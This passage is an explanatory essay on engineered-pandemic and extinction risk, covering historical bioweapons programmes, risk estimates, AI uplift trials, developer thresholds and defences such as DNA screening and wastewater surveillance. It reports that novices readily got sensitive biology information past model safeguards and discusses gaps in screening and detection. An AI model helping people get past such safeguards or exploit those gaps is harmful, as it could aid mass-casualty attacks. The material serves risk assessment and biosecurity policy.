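The means are getting cheaper too. As a rough model, the yearly hazard from individuals and small groups is

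*h* = *N* × *a* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of people with the tools and training to attempt an attack, *a* is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could make an attempt, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The hazard is then 1 in 10,000 a year. If cheaper tools bring a million people within reach and nothing else changes, it is 1 in 10. In practice beginners would fail more often, and long training may screen out some dangerous people, so *a* and *s* would change as well. But the hazard can clearly rise a long way without anybody becoming more malicious. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes automated laboratories that already remove some of the need for years of hands-on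 training.

### States, a cult and accidents

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme. It signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme and employed tens of thousands of people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) recounts that Soviet scientists made pathogens deadlier, hardier and more difficult to diagnose or treat. A government with enough money and scientists can evidently make pathogens more dangerous than their natural forms.

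Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's existence. A government that wants to win a war has little use for a disease that would also kill its own citizens. But the two researchers worry that a regime that fears invasion might want such a weapon as a deterrent. States used biological weapons, or may have used them, 18 times between 1915 and 2000. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, though one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

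According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. It had trained scientists, its own laboratories and a lot of money. Yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody, and it turned to nerve gas, killing 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Secrecy probably made the failures worse, since the cult's scientists couldn't easily ask outside experts what they were doing wrong.

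Other attackers have had little more success. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 risk assessment that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only deaths were the five caused by the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, a specialist with decades of experience, but he died before any trial.

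People can also release pathogens by accident. In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 1979 a leak from a Soviet military laboratory killed at least 66 people. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, one accident has already killed millions, and the record is much worse than the count of terrorist attacks suggests.

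So far, the people who wanted to kill everybody have lacked the skill to do it. Those who had the skill mostly worked for governments that wanted to survive. This is encouraging, but it is based on only a handful of cases, and cheaper tools could give the ability to people who want to use it.

### Three ways to estimate the extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three methods of estimating the yearly chance that biological weapons or dangerous research would end humanity.

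The first estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. The participants were asked the right question, but they had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, and nobody had tested their judgement beforehand.

The second method starts from laboratory work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The 2015 risk assessment put the chance that an accident in American research would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. That gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe.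 They call this number "somewhat arbitrary", and it affects the answer more than any other.

The third method extrapolates from smaller attacks and wars. The death tolls of terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, which means that multiplying the number of deaths by ten always divides the frequency by the same factor, about three for chemical and biological attacks. The chance that such an attack kills more than *x* people is roughly *x*^(−0.5), or 0.000014 for five billion deaths. If there is one attack a year, and so many deaths have a 10% chance of eventually leading to extinction, the risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for wars, assuming biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the very worst ones, gives 0.5 in a million.

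| Method | Yearly chance of extinction | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 150 |
| Pandemics from laboratory research | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 42,000 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Power law, war | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 67,000 |

The table converts the survey answer to a constant yearly rate. The highest figure is more than ten thousand times the lowest. The power-law method, which looks the most objective, extrapolates from attacks that mostly killed a few people, or none, to an event that would kill billions. Most of those attacks did not involve a contagious disease. Contagion could make huge death tolls more likely than the curve implies, while isolated populations and countermeasures could make them less likely.

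Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider their last two methods conservative because both rely on the past, whereas the main danger comes from technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. This seems broadly right, and it means the figures are better estimates of the hazard around 2017 than of the hazard in 2040.

### Killing millions and killing everyone

A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, without coming close to causing extinction. To meet the Persuasion Tournament's definition of extinction, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The two events therefore need separate estimates of yearly probability.

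Isolation and resistance limit natural diseases, and they would hinder an engineered one too. An engineered disease would also have to overcome any treatments people developed in the meantime, and if it mutated after release, the versions that spread best might not be the deadliest. Some places can also shut themselves off, as American Samoa did when it kept out the 1918 influenza with a strict quarantine. The disease killed about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa.

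Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that disease has occasionally wiped out species, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island. European diseases helped to destroy some Native American peoples almost completely, and the Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population. No known disease combines extreme lethality, easy spread and resistance to treatment, but each trait exists somewhere in nature. A human designer might combine them, even though evolution is unlikely to.

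The historical cases are weaker evidence for the risk of extinction than they seem. Native American peoples met several new diseases at once, often along with war and displacement, and a 98% loss worldwide would still leave about 160 million people. Each dangerous trait exists in some organism, but it may not be possible to combine them all in one, since a change that improves one trait may impair another. However, the survivors might be scattered and unable to restore farming or industry, and an attacker could release more than one disease. Extinction from an engineered pandemic therefore seems possible but very difficult to bring about, even for a competent group that wanted it, though a global catastrophe short of extinction is much easier to imagine.

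### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists described the danger of mirror bacteria, to which the usual reassurances about disease might not apply. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like a glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from components of the opposite handedness. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to recognise it.

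*The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises the 300-page technical report behind the warning. The report describes how mirror organisms might spread across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. Because such an organism would not depend on human hosts, it could persist in the environment after most people had died or gone into isolation, which makes it a more plausible cause of extinction than an ordinary contagious disease. But nobody has made one, and it is uncertain how well it would grow when most of the available food has the wrong handedness for it.

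Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the ability to create it was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Some researchers had already begun working towards it, including Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave the project up. Adamala and her colleagues arranged meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025 to scrutinise the findings and discuss prevention. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, was still asking what anyone was doing to prevent a catastrophe.

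Mirror life is a fairly good case for the early-warning view. Scientists noticed the danger well before anyone could create mirror life, and stopping a few expensive research programmes is much easier than watching thousands of small laboratories. But the warning time depends on the ten-year estimate, and AI that speeds up biology would shorten it.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Whether AI helps attackers depends partly on whether it can replace laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this by recruiting 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic,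 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the internet group. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language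 model.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. So few people finished the core tasks that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. But even the participants who succeeded were a long way from making a weapon, because they had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to join the steps into a complete project.

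Results from computer-based tests are very different. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. About 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

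The obvious explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and can't easily write down. Sceptics have long argued that it protects the world from amateur bioweapons, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures support them. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, answer that the term covers very different skills. Drawing on long laboratory experience, they estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks but needs years of experience to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented.

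A reanalysis of the trial also weakens the sceptics' explanation. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one of the core tasks, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used the right materials and the right general approach in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Many participants therefore failed before manual skill could matter, often after wrong advice from a model. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may overstate how often beginners in general would succeed, because those who found the right approach may have been the most able, but a repeat of the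 trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

### The developers' thresholds

AI companies set thresholds for biological danger and add safeguards when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, describes two such thresholds. A model reaches the lower if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

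Anthropic says nobody can be certain that Mythos 5.1 has reached the lower threshold, but it treats the model as if it has and uses filters and restricted access to reduce the risk. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold. Specialists who tested the model found that it was excellent at reviewing research but had few original ideas, was too optimistic about its plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. None rated it equal to a world-leading expert.

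In an April 2026 trial, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult virology task with help from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Their plans contained an average of 4.3 mistakes that would each have ruined the work. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. For the next major version, Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision on the higher threshold "much less clear" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

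Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. In the exercises he quotes, no team using the model produced a plan that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability, which is one level below "Critical". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the stronger of the two models was highly capable but not a distinct step up from earlier models.

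The companies made these decisions about their own products, and the thresholds leave room for interpretation. In April, Anthropic defined the higher threshold as significant help towards weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and admitted that on a very literal reading many models already gave such help. By September, the definition required a model to replace scarce experts. The new definition is clearer but harder to meet. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 from outside, points out that the decision relies mostly on exercises with human testers, in which the model showed poor judgement.

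A high benchmark score also does not translate directly into a probability of attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines this gap. Somebody still has to want to cause a pandemic, obtain materials and carry out the work without being caught. Quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked the scientists. Legitimate research can look much the same, so the cases don't prove that any of them meant harm. But these users were scientists, and a trial with beginners can't measure how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

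### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters and other leading generalists on the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the annual risk stayed constant, 0.3% a year would amount to about 9% over thirty years, and 1.5% to about 36%.

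If AI let half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus, the experts estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.25%. They expected it to fall to 0.4%, removing nearly nine tenths of the risk AI had added, if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders.

A later survey suggests that the risk is still below 1.5% a year, even though one of OpenAI's models had already matched the virologists by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters and specialists about the laboratory trial before its results came out. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 was still 0.3%, although the question also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The respondents had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. After they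 learned that 5% had done so, their median estimate fell to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI increased the success rate from 5% to 25%.

Both surveys covered accidents as well as attacks, and neither included a question about extinction. The power law for terrorism gives a crude way to convert their estimates into extinction risks. It implies that about one in 220 events that kill 100,000 people would kill five billion, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. A 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people then implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 750,000, and a 1.5% risk implies about 1 in 150,000.

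The lower result nearly matches the forecast of the Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters, if their forecast for 2100 is spread evenly over the years. The biorisk experts' median was a hundred times higher. If human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people continue at today's rate of 0.3% a year, about one in 23 would have to end humanity for the experts' figure to be right, which is hard to believe. Their figure is more plausible if the hazard grows a great deal later in the century, as more people become able to design pathogens or somebody creates mirror life.

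## Detecting and stopping an engineered pandemic

An attacker usually needs the right DNA to start a pandemic, and suppliers can refuse to sell it. If a pathogen gets out anyway, people have to notice the outbreak, keep hospitals and power stations running, slow the spread, and make vaccines and drugs.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies or make it themselves on benchtop machines. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a plausible reason to want it. The screening software is cheap, and some non-profits give theirs away. Most of the expense is paying staff to check customers and investigate false alarms.

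Voluntary screening has not worked well. In 2023 a team at MIT tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of them shipped the order.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued stricter DNA screening rules (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. New machines must run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening programs. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The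 policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president could revise it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticism from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it does not address the many machines already in use, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to private customers.

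*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Some suppliers would still fail, so the plan also calls for keeping attackers uncertain about which ones. AI-designed proteins may be harder to recognise, although NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a trial watermark for them.

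Screening is probably most useful against individuals and small groups. A government with its own laboratories can make the DNA it wants.

### Reading the sewage

Doctors detect most outbreaks when they see patients with an unusual illness. Laboratories then run PCR tests, each of which looks for a particular known pathogen. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares PCR to searching a document for one word, and compares metagenomic sequencing to reading the document.

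In metagenomic sequencing, technicians break all the genetic material in a sample into short fragments, and a machine reads them. Software compares these reads with reference databases to identify the organisms they came from. It can also flag reads that look engineered or that match nothing known. Wastewater is a convenient sample because it covers a whole city, including infected people who feel well and never see a doctor.

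Viruses are hard to detect in sewage because most of the genetic material there comes from bacteria, many of which live in the pipes. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated viruses' share of the sequencing reads by combining data from four earlier studies with local infection rates. When 1% of a population catches the COVID-19 virus in a week, the virus's share of the reads ranges from 3.8 in 10 billion to 2.4 in 10 million, depending on the study. A sample with a billion reads would therefore contain anywhere from about 240 reads from the virus to, most likely, none. Sewer conditions and laboratory methods probably explain much of the difference.

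The team then estimated the yearly cost, at one site, of collecting 100 reads from a new virus before a given share of the population had caught it.

| Type of virus and method | Before 1% infected | Before 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
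| Like the COVID-19 virus, enriched | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

Enrichment uses molecular probes to capture known viruses before sequencing. It makes detection much cheaper for viruses that match the probes, but it may make unexpected viruses harder to find, which is a serious drawback in a system meant to catch new ones.

Influenza is harder to detect than norovirus because much less of it ends up in sewage. According to *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*, it would typically take three runs a week on a large sequencing machine to flag a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2% of people had caught it. The consumables for each run have a list price of about $16,000, which comes to $2.5 million a year.

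The largest American effort is CASPER, a network of laboratories that was processing samples from twenty cities in October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. It has flagged one engineered virus, which was harmless and came from vaccine research near a sampling site. SecureBio (2026) reports that the network has detected measles 21 times, including a single case in an area with over a million people, but nobody knows how many cases it missed. Lungfish (2026), a team that shares its results with health departments, found measles in the wastewater of two states before anyone had reported a case there.

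Narrow AI already helps with this work. SecureBio's software flagged so many genetic sequencing reads that its specialists could barely keep up. Having language models sort the obvious cases cut the specialists' workload by about 80%.

Other countries are at an earlier stage. The UK Health Security Agency has announced a wastewater project to detect a range of emerging pathogens (UKHSA, 2025), and *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* is a study of one province.

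### Watching travellers

An airport may give earlier warning than a city's sewers if the outbreak starts abroad. Aircraft waste also spends less time among sewer bacteria. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) compared samples from Boston's airport with samples from the city's treatment plant. Human viruses typically made up about 13 times as large a share of the reads from the airport. If 1 in 1,000 people had COVID-19, the sequencing needed to find the virus would cost about $1,000 for a city sample and $75 for an aircraft sample. But the comparison used only four days of samples from one airport. Aircraft samples also contain waste from far fewer people, so they are more likely to miss a rare infection.

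Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes a national American detection system that would cost up to $100 million a year. Nasal swabs from volunteers at 20 airports would cost $44 million and detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Aircraft wastewater from six airports would cost $10 million and detect a somewhat different set of pathogens before 0.04% of travellers had caught them. Most of the rest would pay for sequencing samples from patients who had tested negative for known diseases.

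These detection figures come from simulations and refer to travellers, who may catch a disease earlier or later than everyone else. The existing programme is also much smaller. CBS News reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tests aircraft wastewater at only four airports.

Air sampling may also help. *Environmental air monitoring in international airports* found the COVID-19 virus in 98.3% of air samples and influenza A in 17.2%. But both viruses were already common, so this is weak evidence that air samplers would catch a new virus while it was still rare.

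### What a late alarm costs

Suppose that a virus spreads through a city of a million people and the total number infected doubles every four days. Growth from a share *a* of the population to a share *b* takes

4 × log₂(*b*/*a*) days.

In a population of one million, 1,000 people have caught the virus at 0.1% and 10,000 at 1%. Detecting it at 1% instead of 0.1% therefore means 9,000 more infections. It also means detecting it 13.3 days later, since a tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10) of four days each.

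Slow processing can do just as much harm. In August 2026 the typical time from collecting a CASPER sample to getting a usable result was 14 days, according to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*. In that time infections would double three and a half times, an elevenfold increase. The fastest result so far took seven days. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the delay to three days, mainly by improving transport, automation and data processing.

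| Infected when the sample is taken | Days to a result | Infected when the alarm comes | Days left until half the city is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.17% | 33 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 1.1% | 22 |
| 1% | 3 | 1.7% | 20 |
| 1% | 14 | 11% | 9 |

The last column is slightly too pessimistic because an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. But even the best case leaves only about a month.

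### From alarm to vaccine

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic pathogen. That would be more than three times as fast as the response to COVID-19.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
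| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives a trial vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Final-stage trials of the first two mRNA vaccines begin | 198 |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that theirs works | 303 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises it | 326 |

An alarm that comes 13 days sooner is therefore no use unless people also slow the spread. It is possible to work out roughly how much they would have to slow it. Suppose they want to keep total infections below 10% of the city until a vaccine arrives after *T* days. If the alarm comes when a share *a* has caught the virus, the doubling time must rise from four days to at least

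*D* = *T*/log₂(10%/*a*).

If each infection leads to the next after five days and cases double every *D* days, an infected person infects 2^(5/*D*) others on average, or 2.4 when the doubling time is four days. The reduction in transmission needed is as follows.

| Infected when the alarm comes | Vaccine after 100 days | Vaccine after 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% | 55% |
| 1% | 53% | 56% |

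A reduction of 58% would stop the growth. In every case, people have to prevent about half of all transmission and keep doing so for months. An earlier alarm only slightly lowers the necessary reduction, but it leaves more time to organise the response, and fewer people fall ill in the meantime. The calculation also overstates how soon vaccines would help, because authorising one does not immediately protect anybody.

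European lockdowns in the spring of 2020 reduced transmission by more than this, at enormous cost. Better equipment might achieve part of that reduction while letting people keep working.

### Respirators for essential workers

A respirator seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes in. A disposable N95 removes at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to filter. Leaks around the edge matter more than the filter, so American workplace rules assume a well-fitted N95 or reusable half-mask cuts exposure to a tenth, and a full-face mask cuts it to a fiftieth.

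Trials have not clearly shown how much this reduces infection. In one trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, 9.3% of health workers assigned N95s caught the virus, compared with 10.5% of those assigned ordinary medical masks, and the difference could be due to chance. The participants wore the equipment while caring for patients, and many may have caught the virus elsewhere. Such trials are a poor guide to how well better respirators would protect a power station's staff who wore them throughout every shift during a deadly pandemic.

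The shortage of respirators was a clearer problem. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, but officials thought a severe pandemic might require up to 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators would ease the shortage because one mask can last for years if its filters are replaced occasionally. At $40 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion. Yet hospitals still rely mainly on disposable respirators, and few governments appear to store reusable ones for the people who run water systems and food depots.

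Workers who supply electricity, water and food are especially important in the worst pandemics, because people who stay at home to avoid a very deadly disease still need these things. A disease that kills 10% of the population could kill many more people indirectly if these workers stop coming to work.

### Cleaner indoor air

In a well-mixed room, airborne virus builds up until people remove it as fast as an infected person breathes it out. The concentration then settles at

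*C* = *G*/(*λV*),

where *G* is the amount of virus breathed out per hour, *V* is the volume of the room and *λ* is the number of air changes per hour. Filtration and ultraviolet light also count towards *λ*, since they remove or disable the virus without replacing the air. Doubling *λ* halves the amount of virus that people inhale, and when the dose is low, it roughly halves their chance of infection.

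For example, suppose ventilation gives a classroom of 200 cubic metres two air changes an hour. A portable filter that cleans 500 cubic metres an hour adds 2.5 more, which cuts the dose by 56%. A second filter brings the total reduction to 71%. Filters of this size cost a few hundred dollars each. They do little for someone talking face to face with an infected person, and nothing for infections caught in other rooms, so transmission across a city would fall by less.

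Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres. It disables airborne microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, it reduced airborne bacteria by more than 98%. This was equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, far more than ordinary ventilation can provide.

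There is less evidence that germicidal light prevents disease in everyday life. During a measles epidemic in 1941, 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in Philadelphia classrooms with an older type of ultraviolet lamp, compared with 54% in classrooms without it. Later school studies did not find the same benefit, perhaps because the children also mixed on buses and at home. In a recent trial in Australian care homes, ultraviolet units in shared areas reduced respiratory infections by about 9%, though this could be due to chance. Far-UVC lamps also produce some ozone, and data on long-term exposure are limited. The lamps cost several hundred to a few thousand dollars each, and few buildings have them.

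Filters and ultraviolet light can protect people from a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. They should also work against mirror bacteria, which a filter would catch as easily as ordinary bacteria of the same size. If a building already has them, they start protecting people before anyone detects the outbreak.

### Vaccines and drugs

An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions for making a piece of a pathogen, which trains the immune system to recognise that pathogen. Once scientists know the pathogen's genome, they can design a candidate quickly. Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome was published. Making doses and testing them in people took most of the next eleven months.

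To meet the 100-day target, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund, wants to do much of this work in advance. Scientists would develop and test prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, and factories and trial sites would be ready. When a new virus appeared, scientists would only have to adapt the prototype for its family. CEPI sought $3.5 billion for its work from 2022 to 2026. A modelling study led by Imperial College London estimated that meeting the target in 2020 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19.

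Developing a vaccine quickly depends on knowing what to put in it. COVID-19 was a fairly easy case because scientists had already studied the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. By contrast, there is still no vaccine against HIV more than forty years after doctors first described AIDS. Somebody might engineer a pathogen to resist existing vaccines, which faster factories would not solve. AI may help design new vaccines, but trial participants would still need time to develop immunity and encounter the disease.

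Manufacturing and distributing vaccines also takes time. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, only about 8% of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Treatments can arrive sooner than vaccines if an existing drug happens to work. By June 2020 a British trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. New drugs took longer, and American regulators authorised the antiviral Paxlovid only in December 2021, a year after the first vaccines.

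### How warning can fail

Some diseases spread long before anyone falls ill. HIV had probably infected more than 100,000 people by the time doctors described AIDS in 1981. One of the threats SecureBio worries about most is an engineered virus that behaves like HIV but spreads faster.

Sewage may be a poor place to look for such a virus. Grimm and colleagues found no reads from several long-lasting infections, including hepatitis C, in at least two of their four studies. SecureBio has therefore begun to examine whether monitoring donated blood could fill the gap. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth* argues that a silent pathogen is unlikely to be detected early enough to stamp it out, but that detection even after 1 in 100 people had caught it would be much better than none. This seems right, especially for a slow virus. If infections doubled every two months, the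 share of people infected would take more than six months to rise from 1% to 10%. But people already infected would need a treatment, which might not exist.

An attacker could also release a pathogen in several places. If cases double every four days, ten equal outbreaks reach any given total about 13 days sooner than one. Travel restrictions would achieve little, and countries would find it harder to send one another doctors and equipment. Several different pathogens would be worse, as each would need its own vaccine, trials and production lines. Respirators and clean air would work against all the airborne ones at once.

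Governments can also fail to act on a timely alarm. Britain ordered its first COVID-19 lockdown 53 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. Officials had reason to hesitate because closing a city is very expensive and most alarms turn out to be minor. If a detection system produced one false alarm a month and a real attack came once a century, there would be 1,200 false alarms for every attack.

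Asimov Press' *Defense-Forward Biosecurity* describes BioWatch, a network of air samplers in 30 cities that the United States set up after the 2001 anthrax letters. By the end of 2014, the system had raised 149 alarms, none of them caused by an attack. Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) warns that metagenomic sequencing could repeat earlier mistakes unless health departments also get trained staff and agreed plans for responding to a signal. For example, they could decide in advance which result requires a second sample, which triggers testing of patients and which justifies closing schools.

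### Treaties and money

On 20 May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It is not yet in force, because countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their output of vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it free. In return, they would get quick access to pathogen samples and genetic data.

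Governments missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases would take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, but one of the agreement's architects disagreed, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

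Even a finished agreement would be limited, because it gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations and because the United States, which has much of the world's vaccine industry, left WHO in January 2026.

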